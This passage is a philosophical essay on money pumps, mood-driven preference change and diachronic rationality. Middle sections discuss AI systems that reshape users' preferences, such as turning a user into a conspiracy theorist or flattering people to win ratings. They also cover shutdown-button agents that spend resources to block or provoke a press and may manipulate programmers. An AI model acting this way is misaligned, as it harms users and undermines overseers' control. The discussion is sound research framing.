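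An anxious holder with a ticket for B would pay just as much to stay anxious. If someone calmed it down, it would pay 3 to swap back to A, and the value of its position by its anxious ranking would fall from 10 to 3. The agent's mood at the time determines what it pays to protect, as with the lock it might buy for its ticket.

An agent that cares only about its state at payoff has less reason to guard its state. If it learns that someone will make it anxious on the day of payout, it can pay 3 to swap A for B and enjoy its prize as much as before, so it would pay at most 3 for the guard. It can still lose money on round trips if it wrongly expects each induced mood to last until payout, when the trader already plans to reverse it. Telling the agent about the plan would prevent these losses.

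### Sad films and highlighter pens

*Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) tested whether a mood from one situation affects prices in another. The researchers recruited 199 people, mostly students, for what looked like two unrelated studies. In one, participants watched a four-minute clip of a boy's mentor dying, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. In the other, they put a value on a set of highlighter pens. Half already had the pens and chose between keeping them and taking various amounts of cash. The rest chose between receiving the pens and receiving the cash. The researchers picked one choice at random and carried it out.

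After watching the film of fish, owners wanted $4.80 on average for the pens, while people without them valued them at $3.70. Disgust lowered both prices and closed the gap. Sadness lowered the owners' price but raised the non-owners', so sad people valued the pens more if they didn't have them. No participant guessed that the film was meant to affect the prices. The pens would presumably outlast the sadness, so how participants would feel when using them can't easily explain the result. Either sadness changed their preferences when they chose, or they expected to stay sad.

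If the same sad person would sell the pens cheaply and then pay more to get them back, a trader could profit by changing that person's mood only once. The experiment suggests this money pump but doesn't show that it would work, because different people set the two prices, and those without the pens were choosing between two gifts instead of spending their own money.

*The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* (Garg, Williams and Lerner, 2018) repeated the half of the experiment in which people didn't own the item, using 111 students, different films and a water bottle. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 on average and the others at $5.35, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Combining this with the original result gave an estimate of 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.77. The effect on owners has less support, although Lerner and colleagues mention that they found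 it again in a second study. Lerner also co-wrote the replication, so an independent one would be stronger evidence.

The students' sadness would have let a seller charge about a dollar more per bottle. The seller would profit only if showing each customer a 12-minute film cost less than that, which seems unlikely for a salesperson but easy for a website.

Sadness also seems to make people less patient. In three experiments reported in *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (Lerner, Li and Weber, 2013), people chose between money now and more money later. To avoid waiting three months, the median sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less than the median participant in a neutral state. If the neutral participant would have accepted $80 today, the sad one would have accepted between about $53 and $70.

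The effect was smaller among smokers. In *Sadness, but not all negative emotions, heightens addictive substance use*, Dorison, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 398 smokers questions such as whether they would prefer 2 puffs now or 5 in 20 minutes. Those who had watched a sad clip and written about a loss of their own were 0.19 standard deviations more impatient. A repeat with 362 smokers gave 0.15, which was not significant on its own (p = 0.073), and the combined estimate was 0.17. Sad smokers wanted 8.1% more puffs per minute of waiting, compared with 6.9% for the others. These puffs were hypothetical, but a later study with real cigarettes also found more impatience. Since nobody would have waited longer than half an hour, the smokers may have expected, correctly, to still be sad when they smoked. The choices about money three months away are better evidence that sadness changes how people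 rank later outcomes.

More recently, *Does sadness bring myopia* (2024) reported that induced sadness made college students less patient, especially when the rewards were large. The evidence for other moods is weaker. FORRT's *Happiness and Time Preference* lists one failed attempt to replicate a 2011 finding about happiness and patience. *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024) describes a replication that only partly supported the theory behind many of these predictions, which holds that each emotion brings its own way of judging a situation. Sadness seems reasonably likely to affect prices and patience, but we shouldn't assume that any mood can be used to change any choice.

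### Informing, changing and manipulating

A trader can get the ticket holder to swap without doing anything objectionable. Suppose the trader truthfully says that B now comes with a bonus of 5. The calm holder values B and the bonus at 11, so it swaps. If asked beforehand, the holder would have said that it would want to swap on learning of such a bonus. The trader has given the holder information without changing its ranking.

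A friend who helps the anxious holder calm down changes its ranking, but the holder may have asked for this and be glad of it. The trader with the frightening film changes the ranking in a way the calm holder would have refused, and does so to sell it something, which looks like manipulation. Whether the information is true isn't enough to distinguish help from manipulation, since a vivid account of a real plane crash may tell the holder nothing new about the risks of flying and still leave it too anxious to keep A.

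The hard part is saying what an agent "would accept" when its answer depends on its state. One proposal is to compare the agent with how it would have developed if left alone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence this way in a study of AI systems that can change what people want. But therapy and teaching are supposed to change people, so we can't object to every departure from the natural course, which may itself be bad.

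The person's consent, whether given before or after the influence, is not a reliable test of whether it is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. He would welcome an AI assistant that pushed him towards poetry, but once he became a poet he would hate it. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up happily eating fast food. She approves of the result only because the assistant has changed what she wants.

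A stricter test, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, requires the result to be at least as good as if the system had done nothing, according to every ranking the person could come to have. This can be too strict. Someone with a phobia might, while frightened, prefer to go on avoiding what they fear, which would rule out a treatment they otherwise want. The test can also be too permissive. If the trader frightens the holder and then gives it B and 5 in exchange for A, the holder is better off by both rankings (11 against 10 when calm, and 15 against 6 when anxious). This passes the test even if the holder would have strongly objected to being frightened, because the rankings cover only tickets and money.

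### When an AI system can change what people want

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in steps. At each step the system takes an action, which affects the next situation, and a reward function scores the step. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as emotions and beliefs. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the situation.

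Two of these reward functions may score the same step differently, so the model allows the score to depend on the state at the time of choice. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by every reward function the person could reach. Adding θ to the description of the situation doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which function to use for scoring.

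In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. In his natural state, Bob doesn't want to see them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he is influenced into becoming one, he wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing them. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 by his natural reward function and 100 by his influenced one. Leaving him alone in his natural state scores 0.

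Suppose the system maximizes the total of Bob's scores at the time of each step. Showing him conspiracies lowers the total by 100 at the first step and adds 100 at every later one. The system breaks even after two steps and is ahead by 100 after three, so any system that plans for three steps or more will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Much like a trader with a low c, it takes a loss once to make the change and then benefits repeatedly. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of problems in which the system can permanently replace one reward function with another. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

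Planning one step at a time isn't a safe alternative. A website that optimizes only for the next click will show people clickbait, even though this lowers their trust and their later scores. Planning further ahead would account for these effects. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
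| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Still makes Derek a poet, and never aims higher than the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no change allowed to how they would have developed | Often leaves nothing to do |
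| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Shows clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Designers may choose badly, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Leaves nothing to do in Bob's case |

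(ParetoUD also chooses, among the policies that pass its test, one that no other such policy improves on for some reward functions without making it worse for others.)

Some existing training methods resemble these objectives. Training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time is close to maximizing real-time reward. Chatbot developers often train their models on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to maximizing final reward and can encourage the models to flatter people or hide inconvenient information.

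These simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also make it doubtful that a better formula alone would solve the problem. Suppose the numbers in Bob's case instead described taking someone on strenuous walks, which they hate until they get fit and love afterwards. Many people would want the system to take them on the walks, even though the equivalent action seems objectionable in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make difficult judgements about which influence is legitimate.

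*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving up the search for the right set of preferences. Instead, an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people affected should agree on these norms. A norm can forbid a method. We can agree that a shop assistant shouldn't frighten customers even if we haven't decided whether the calm or the anxious customer is right about the tickets. Norms help less with Alice, because people may well disagree about whether a good assistant should order the fast food when she asks for it.

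### Switching goals on a signal

Engineers might deliberately build an agent whose ranking changes. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an AI system that pursues one goal until someone presses a switch and another goal afterwards. The system should preserve the switch without wanting to prevent or cause the press. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the case in which the later goal is to shut down. Its agent acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again.

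The agent has a single utility function, which uses the normal goal if nobody presses the button and the shutdown goal if somebody does, so someone must decide how much a successful shutdown is worth compared with success at the normal goal. Suppose normal success is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Either change subtracts 1 from its utility, but only if it carries on with its normal goal.

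| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent that values shutting down too little will spend resources to keep its shutdown button from being pressed. If it values shutting down too much, it will spend resources to get the button pressed, and might do something alarming so that its programmers press it. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. They also warn against treating every action that uses resources and makes a press less likely as manipulation. For example, an agent might put extra effort into making sure that the machines it builds can be shut down too, which might reassure the programmers enough that they don't press the button.

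Setting the two values equal works in this example, but the value of carrying on can change. An agent that wins a lottery suddenly has more to lose from a shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making an AI system indifferent to a signal of this kind, and Soares and colleagues do so by compensating the agent for the switch. For each first action a, they add to the value of shutting down

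f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a].

Here E is the expected value, given the action and whether someone presses the button. The agent then expects the same utility either way and won't give up anything to change the chance of a press.

Compensation distorts the agent's bets, however, because the agent chooses as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the normal utility given no press is 10, and the compensation raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up as much as 5 to do so, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

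The agent would also bet 1,000 to win 1 that nobody will press the button, even if it thought a press was almost certain, because the compensation would cover the loss. This isn't a Dutch book, since the agent wins the bet if nobody presses the button. But anyone who expects a press can profit on average by taking the other side, and someone who can press the button can guarantee a win.

The agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If this causes harm during a shutdown, the expected shutdown utility falls and f rises to compensate. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem, but they consider this one harder because it comes from the compensation itself.

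*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends the opposite approach, in which the agent's goal is to be shut down. It acknowledges that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but argues that the problem is not so serious, because an agent that can reach the button will simply press it. That takes almost no effort, so the agent doesn't need to alarm its programmers into doing it. An agent that can't reach the button may still have a reason to alarm them.

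## Is it irrational to lose money through a change of preference?

An agent that swaps ticket A for ticket B when anxious, and back again when calm, pays for a ticket it could have kept for free. Philosophers disagree about whether this shows a fault in its reasoning. Some think a rational agent should coordinate with itself over time. Others think rationality concerns only what an agent thinks and wants at one moment. A third group thinks the agent should choose by averaging what it wants at different times. The loss is good evidence of a fault if the agent's preferences are circular at a single moment, but much weaker evidence if they change over time.

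### The case for a fault

*Time-Slice Rationality* (Hedden, 2015) describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who keeps changing his mind about quantum mechanics without learning anything new. He believes in many universes at breakfast and has switched theories three times by afternoon tea. Frank seems irrational even if each of his opinions is respectable by itself. People who find fault with the ticket holder take a similar view of its preferences, that each may be reasonable by itself but switching between them is irrational.

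Pettigrew sets out the argument using theatre tickets. In the morning, someone prefers seeing *Hamilton* to seeing *In the Heights*, but by the afternoon their preference has reversed. A friend offers them a ticket in the morning, either *In the Heights* for free or *Hamilton* for a small price, and they pay for *Hamilton*. In the afternoon they pay again to swap it for *In the Heights*. Taking the free ticket and keeping it would have been better by both rankings. It is irrational to choose an option when another is certain to be better, so it may seem irrational to have preferences that lead to such a choice.

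Pettigrew rejects that last step, because having these preferences is not a choice of something worse. The person may never meet such a friend, and no other preferences would serve them better in every situation. If they had preferred *In the Heights* all day, they would have saved money here. But if they could choose only in the morning, they would have picked the show they actually liked less at the time.

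A defender of the argument could reply that the loss only reveals an inconsistency that was already there. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. A bookmaker can take at least £5 from them whatever Andi's height, but their beliefs would be inconsistent even without a bookmaker. This reply doesn't help with the theatre tickets, because we already knew that the morning and afternoon rankings conflicted, and the question was whether that conflict is irrational.

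Pettigrew uses a result of Mark Schervish's to give a better argument for consistent beliefs. He argues that if someone's beliefs break the laws of probability, some other set of beliefs would earn them more on average over all the bets they might face, whatever the truth turns out to be. But that comparison needs a fixed measure of how good each payout is, and when preferences change, the morning and afternoon selves measure the payouts differently.

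### Two people can lose together

Hedden thinks that what someone ought to believe at a given time doesn't depend directly on what they believe at other times. The past matters only through its effects on their present state of mind. Their expectations about their own later opinions should count in the same way as their expectations about other people's.

Hedden supports this with a thought experiment. A machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body, and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But if we know what evidence the copy in Los Angeles has, we can work out what she should believe about physics without settling that question.

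Hedden also argues that rationality means thinking sensibly given one's present perspective. Someone eating cereal today should be certain of it, but in ten years, when they have forgotten, they should be unsure whether they ate cereal that day. A rule requiring them to stay certain would be absurd.

On this view, a Dutch book spread over time proves nothing about rationality, because two rational people can also end up with a result that both consider worse than another they could have reached. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart 2023), the police arrest Andy and Betty for robbery and hold them separately. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both inform, each gets seven. If only one informs, that person goes free and the other gets ten years. Each does better by informing, whatever the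 other does, so both inform and get seven years instead of one. Hedden thinks it natural to say that neither the prisoners nor the pair is irrational. On his view, anyone who judges the time slices of one person differently from two people is assuming what the argument was supposed to prove.

Christensen made a similar point in 1991 about two people with different beliefs. Suppose one thinks the chance of rain is 70% and the other thinks it is 40%. A bookmaker can sell the first a bet that pays one dollar if it rains for 70 cents, and buy the same bet from the second for 40 cents. Between them they lose 30 cents whatever the weather, but this shows only that they disagree.

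The calm ticket holder and its anxious future self resemble two business partners who can't trust each other and might pay for protection that neither would otherwise want. The calm holder pays to have tomorrow's offer withdrawn only because it expects its anxious self to accept. This is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner informs on the other whatever the other does.

One might object that prisoners don't care about each other, whereas people usually care about their future selves. Hedden answers that any such concern should already be part of a person's present preferences. He adds that the selves in a Dutch book lose because they disagree about how to promote interests they share. The second point doesn't apply to the ticket holder, whose calm and anxious selves want different things. The first point does apply, because the calm self's values of 10 and 6 already include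 any concern for the anxious self.

Hedden's paper is about beliefs, and its explanation of what is wrong with Frank doesn't carry over easily to tastes. Hedden thinks a body of evidence supports exactly one state of opinion. Since Frank's evidence stays the same all day, he must be wrong for most of the day. The same explanation would apply to the ticket holder only if there were exactly one reasonable way to rank A and B. There may be only one if anxiety makes the holder prefer something plainly bad for it, in which case its preference is at fault even if nobody trades with it. A single reasonable ranking is much less plausible when the choice is between two good holidays.

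Some critics think Hedden leaves out norms that apply over time. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), defends norms that govern mental processes. Snedegar, in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), argues that rationality requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans. Both ideas are plausible, but neither seems to forbid a change of taste. Someone who wants different things in different moods can reason carefully and fill in the details of every plan they still want to carry out.

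Fullhart argues more generally that we shouldn't reject a theory of what people ought to do just because following it can defeat its own aims. Most philosophers already accept this about self-interest in the prisoner's dilemma. Such a theory can still be consistent and tell each person what to do.

### When all the time slices agree

The time slices in Gustafsson's money pumps all have the same preferences, unlike Andy and Betty, who each care about their own sentence.

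One objection is that an agent with circular preferences did nothing wrong by paying at the start, because it couldn't make its later self refuse the later offers. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given the agent's preferences, but says that the argument is aimed at the preferences themselves. Because these are circular, the agent can't keep A for free, so we can trace the loss to a fault that was present at every moment. Hedden could accept this conclusion, since time-slice rationality recognizes faults that exist at a single moment.

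This reply doesn't work against the ticket holder, whose two rankings are each coherent. We could fault the ticket holder only by assuming that the change between the rankings is irrational, which is what the money pump was supposed to show.

Both selves would rather have A for free than A less a fee, so they have a reason to look for a cheap way to bind themselves, just as Andy and Betty would have a reason to sign an enforceable agreement to stay silent. But failing to find a way to bind themselves isn't a mistake in reasoning.

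### Why trading back looks foolish

If no norms of rationality apply across time, something else must explain why it seems so foolish to pay for a swap and then pay to reverse it. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) offers an explanation based on how people want to appear.

Doody compares two game shows. In the first, one box contains a skiing holiday and the other a beach holiday, and you know which is which. You put a $50 voucher in one box and then choose a box to take home. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher with the beach holiday. Then you change your mind and take the skiing holiday without the voucher.

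In the second show, the prizes are a ranch holiday, which you prefer, and a cruise. You don't know which box holds which, but everyone knows there is a five in six chance that the ranch is in box B. You put the voucher in box B, then learn that the ranch is in box A, and take box A. In both shows you could have had the same holiday and an extra $50, but only your choices in the first seem irrational.

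Doody thinks the difference is that you could have hidden your misfortune in the first show by taking the beach holiday, because nobody would have known that your preference had changed. In the second show, everyone could see that you had lost a bet, whichever box you took. Doody suggests that because people depend on cooperation and prefer predictable partners, we have developed a lasting desire to tell a flattering and plausible story about ourselves. Someone who openly reverses a choice frustrates that desire for little gain, and this is a fault in how they choose at that moment.

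Doody admits that the evolutionary part of this account is speculative, and the pair of cases doesn't rule out a real norm against needless changes of mind. But the desire not to look fickle is easy to recognize, and it could protect an agent from a pump. A calm ticket holder gains 3 by paying 1 to swap B back for A. If it would give up more than 3 to avoid looking fickle, it will keep B, and the trader will collect only one fee. Our ticket holder cares only about tickets and money, so it doesn't have this reason to keep B. Doody thinks we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about such agents, because we are used to judging people.

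### Averaging over past and future selves

Pettigrew recommends treating a decision about one's own life as a decision on behalf of a group made up of one's past, present and future selves. The person keeps their present beliefs about the facts, but assigns each outcome a weighted average of the utilities those selves would give it. Pettigrew includes the other selves' utilities because a future self could reasonably complain if the present self used only its own values. Beliefs don't need averaging, because a rational person's present beliefs already take account of what they know about their beliefs at other times.

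Suppose the ticket holder averages its calm and anxious values. It could always give the calm values a weight of three quarters, or give that weight to the values of its current mood.

| | Fixed weight of ¾ on the calm values | Weight of ¾ on the current mood's values |
|---|---|---|
| When calm | A = 9, B = 7 | A = 9, B = 7 |
| When anxious | A = 9, B = 7 | A = 7, B = 9 |
| With swaps at 1 each | Keeps A | Loses 2 per round trip |

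With fixed weights, the holder also has no reason to pay to have tomorrow's offer withdrawn, because it knows it will refuse. With shifting weights, it still values its favourite ticket at 2 more than the other in each mood, so the trader can keep charging 1 per swap.

A smaller shift can stop this trader. If the current mood has a weight of c, where c is above one half, the holder will pay up to 8c − 4 for a swap. At a price of 1, the swaps stop when c is 0.625 or less. But at c = 0.6 the holder would still pay up to 0.8, so a trader who charged less could continue.

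The holder can lose money even if it always prefers A to B. Suppose it gives its calm values a weight of 0.9 when it is calm and 0.6 when it is anxious, so that it prefers A by 3.2 when calm and by 0.8 when anxious. A trader can give the anxious holder B and 1 in cash for its A, and later charge the calm holder 3 to swap back. The holder ends up with A again but has lost 2. To be safe from every such trader, it needs weights that don't change with its mood.

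It is hard to say what those weights should be. An anxious holder may think its anxious values deserve more weight, so the mood can affect the weights as well as the rankings. Pettigrew thinks the only principled fixed weights are equal ones, but he sees two problems with them, one of which is that people who had to give every self equal weight might feel alienated from their own decisions.

Equal weights can also favour changing one's values to suit the world. Suppose your past, present and future selves would all rate your life at 5, but you could make your future self rate it at 8 without changing anything else in the world. The average would rise from 5 to 6, so under equal weights you should do it. Pettigrew cites evidence that training as a police officer makes people value conformity more. With equal weights, people might have to choose careers partly by how well each career would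 mould their values to fit it. Giving any weight to future selves creates some pressure of this kind.

Pettigrew therefore lets the weights shift and accepts that this can make people exploitable. That fits his view that being exploitable doesn't show that someone is irrational, but it also means his rule doesn't guarantee that the money pump will stop.

Averaging the selves' utilities also requires a common scale. Suppose we double all the anxious holder's utilities, including the value of a unit of cash. It makes the same choices while anxious, and still pays up to 4 to swap A for B. But its anxious values are now 12 for A and 20 for B, so the equally weighted averages are 11 for A and 13 for B, instead of 8 for each. We can't tell which scale is right from the holder's behaviour within either mood. We could set each mood's worst ticket at 0 and its best at 1, but that assumes the choice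 matters equally in both moods.

The advice can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew solves this by including every detail that any of the selves would care about.

### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's example of the Russian nobleman is a useful test of all three answers. In a version that Fullhart takes from Hedden, the nobleman is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent right-winger by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a binding contract now to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he does both, the donations cancel out.

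At each age he prefers to donate to his own side, whatever he does at the other age. He therefore donates twice and spends the whole inheritance, although at both ages he would rather donate nothing than do both. Unlike the ticket holder, he is in a true prisoner's dilemma with himself. We can illustrate his rankings with equally spaced numbers:

| Donations | Value at 20 | Value at 60 | Equal weights | Weight of ¾ on his values at 20 |
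|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right only | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Those who think that a rational agent must coordinate with itself can say that the man has wasted $100,000. But it is hard to say when he went wrong. At 20 he correctly predicts what he will do at 60, and signing the contract is his best response. At 60 he can't undo the contract. Nor can we fault him just for changing his politics, since people sometimes do that for good reasons.

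According to time-slice rationality, the nobleman's earlier and later selves are like two voters who give equal amounts to opposing parties. Each voter might wish that both had kept their money, but we don't usually call such voters irrational. This seems right about each decision, but it doesn't help the nobleman avoid the waste.

If he uses equal weights at both ages, he donates nothing, which both selves prefer to donating twice. If he puts a weight of three quarters on his current values at each age, he again donates twice. With these numbers, the waste stops when the weight on his current values is below two thirds. He can therefore favour his present self somewhat and still avoid the waste, because nobody is adjusting the prices to exploit him.

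However, the nobleman at 20 may refuse to give his later values any weight. He doesn't see the choice between left and right as a matter of taste, and may think that his later self will be wrong. Anyone who averages the two sets of values as equally respectable has already rejected that opinion.

### Passing moods and lasting changes

Changes in values can be sudden or gradual, and brief or lasting, as Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. These differences affect how harshly we judge the person. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student who must choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his sick mother. In Doody's version, the student joins the army, completes his training, and then goes home to her. He would have done better to stay with her from the start, but few people would call him irrational, because the stakes are high, months have passed, and the decision is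 partly about what kind of person to be.

The philosopher Sarah Moss, whom Doody quotes, says we are most inclined to object when people change their minds "quickly, unreflectively, repeatedly, or for strategic reasons". She suggests these features may be evidence that the person hasn't really changed their mind. The ticket holder's moods fit at least part of this description, because they change repeatedly and without reflection. If the choices it makes while anxious don't reflect what it values even at that moment, we can criticize them without appealing to a norm that applies across time.

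A passing mood is also easier to exploit than a permanent change of preference. The trader can sell the same ticket repeatedly only because the holder's old preference keeps coming back. Someone who permanently switches from preferring A to preferring B will pay for one swap and then stop, and that outcome isn't dominated. The nobleman loses more than this because he foresees the change and acts against it in advance.

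Recurring moods also give the agent some evidence for choosing weights. If the ticket holder is calm nine days out of ten, it can check that record in either mood, and both selves might accept it as a basis for fixed weights. They would still have to agree that the weights should depend on the time spent in each mood. The nobleman has no such record at 20 because he has not yet been a right-winger.

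## Do the arguments for expected utility maximization still apply to such an agent?

The usual arguments apply to what the ticket holder wants in each mood, but most don't apply to the change between moods. The best-known theorems concern a single preference ranking. Arguments about sequences of choices cover choices made at different times, but they assume that the agent would choose the same way whenever it faced the same options. If we describe outcomes in enough detail, we can assign the holder one unchanging utility function, but we could do the same for almost any agent.

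### One ranking at a time

The claim that a rational agent maximizes expected utility may mean that its preferences at each moment satisfy the four axioms, or that a single utility function describes its preferences at all times. People often add that an agent that fails either condition risks dominated outcomes.

The ticket holder satisfies the axioms at each moment. A lottery that gives it A with probability p and B otherwise is worth 6 + 4p when it is calm and 10 − 4p when it is anxious, and in each mood it ranks lotteries by the corresponding average. But it needs a separate utility function for each mood. This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns only one ranking at a time.

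The theorem also does not involve losing money. Money pumps make that connection, but a ticket holder that can trade in only one mood never reaches a dominated outcome. Gustafsson would not accept this luck as a defence. He considers a combination of preferences irrational in every situation if it would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. But this principle applies to preferences that an agent holds together. Using it against the ticket holder requires treating Monday's calm ranking and Tuesday's anxious ranking as one combination, and whether we should do that is the point in dispute.

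### What decision trees add

The economist Peter Hammond published an argument in 1988 that derives the axioms from how an agent should behave when it makes choices in sequence. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates it. A decision tree shows every point at which the agent must choose or chance intervenes, and the consequence at the end of each path. A behaviour norm specifies the acceptable moves at each choice in each tree. Hammond requires three things of it:

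- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every possible finite tree.
- Consistency: at any choice, the norm allows the same moves whether we consider the whole tree or only the part that remains.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available, or the same lotteries over them, the norm leads to the same ones in both.

These conditions rule out circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In one tree, it can take B at once or go on to a choice between A and C. By consistency, it would take C at that point, as it would if A and C had been the only options from the start. So the agent never ends up with A in this tree, and by consequentialism it never ends up with A in any tree with the same three options. In the same way, a tree that leaves A and B until last excludes B, and one that leaves B and C until last excludes C. This excludes all three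 options, so no norm that meets the conditions can contain the cycle.

The independence axiom follows in a similar way. Suppose the agent prefers A to B. In one tree, chance either gives it C or lets it choose between A and B, in which case it chooses A. In another, it chooses at the start between a lottery over A and C and a lottery over B and C, with the same probabilities as in the first tree. Both trees make the same lotteries available, so in the second tree it must choose the lottery that includes A. Hammond then adds a continuity condition on how behaviour responds to small changes in probability, and derives expected utility maximization.

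This argument doesn't account for moods. A norm assigns moves to choices in decision trees, but when the ticket holder faces a plain choice between A and B, it takes A on some days and B on others. We could give it a separate norm for each mood, and each norm could meet all the conditions, but we would again have two utility functions.

Hammond calls consistency "almost tautological" because an agent that has reached a choice faces only what remains of the decision tree. That seems right about the agent at that moment. But the agent might have chosen differently yesterday, and the norm doesn't allow for that difference.

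If the holder foresees its moods, it violates consequentialism. When it is calm and makes a single choice between A, A less 2 and B less 1, it takes A. But when it can pay a trader 2 to withdraw tomorrow's offer of B for 1, it pays and ends up with A less 2, even though the same three results are available.

Hammond's argument counts against the ticket holder only if a rational agent's choices can't depend on its mood when it makes them. In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond admits that arguments of this kind "do not really justify" expected utility maximization. He thinks they show that critics should explain how to make sequential decisions, rather than discuss only single choices. This is a fair challenge to the ticket holder, which loses money whether or not it plans ahead.

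*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, a 2018 draft, questions the same kind of argument on different grounds. It considers agents that violate separability, the core requirement of expected utility theory, and therefore end up badly off by their own standards in some sequences of choices. The paper argues that this behaviour doesn't show that an agent is irrational if its attitudes to gambles are part of what it ultimately wants, and not just a guide to getting good outcomes. The ticket holder raises a related difficulty because it has two sets of standards for judging whether it ends up badly off.

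Preferences that depend on the agent's internal state at payoff are much less of a problem for these arguments. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) lets the possible consequences differ between states of the world, and those states can include the agent's mood at payoff.

### "A, chosen while anxious"

If "A, chosen while calm" and "A, chosen while anxious" count as different outcomes, the ticket holder's two rankings no longer conflict, and one utility function can represent both.

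But we can describe any agent as maximizing utility if we include enough in the outcomes. If an outcome includes everything the agent ever does, we can assign a utility of 1 to its actual history and 0 to every other history, so whatever it does maximizes its utility. Hammond accepts that widening the consequences this way makes consequentialism a tautology, and would rather discuss which consequences belong in the description.

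Even so, adding the mood doesn't automatically make the holder's trades sensible. Suppose the holder is anxious now and will be calm when it makes its last choice. If only the mood at the last choice matters, keeping A is worth 10 and buying B and then swapping back is worth 8, so a holder that looked ahead would never buy B. To justify these trades, we would have to suppose that the holder benefits from each choice, much as it would from using the prize for a day.

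We could test whether the anxious holder values the act of choosing B by telling it that if it buys B, the trader will definitely replace it with A before payout, at no charge. The holder may still pay for the swap if it values the choice itself, but it won't if it only wants the prize. Our holder cares only about its final ticket and its cash, so an agent that enjoyed choosing B would be a different agent.

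Some philosophers limit how finely we may divide outcomes. As Gustafsson reports, Broome proposed that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson proposes that we treat outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The two proposals differ if two outcomes are so unlike each other that a rational agent must neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them. Broome's rule would then treat them as the same outcome, which seems wrong, while Gustafsson's would distinguish them.

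Gustafsson applies the limit to someone choosing among staying at home, visiting Rome, and going mountaineering. They prefer home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, but would rather go mountaineering than stay at home if those were the only options, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Staying at home is a different outcome when it is cowardly, since it is reasonable to care about cowardice but not to care, for its own sake, about which other options were available.

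Both limits allow us to include the state at payoff, since someone can reasonably care whether they are cold when they eat their soup.

By contrast, both limits seem to require us to ignore the mood in which the agent chose if the prize, the cash, and the agent's later feelings and memories are all the same. Its preferences then conflict again. The agent could reasonably care about that mood if it would later be ashamed of having given in to anxiety, but this shame is part of how it feels at payoff or afterwards, so we could already include it in the outcome.

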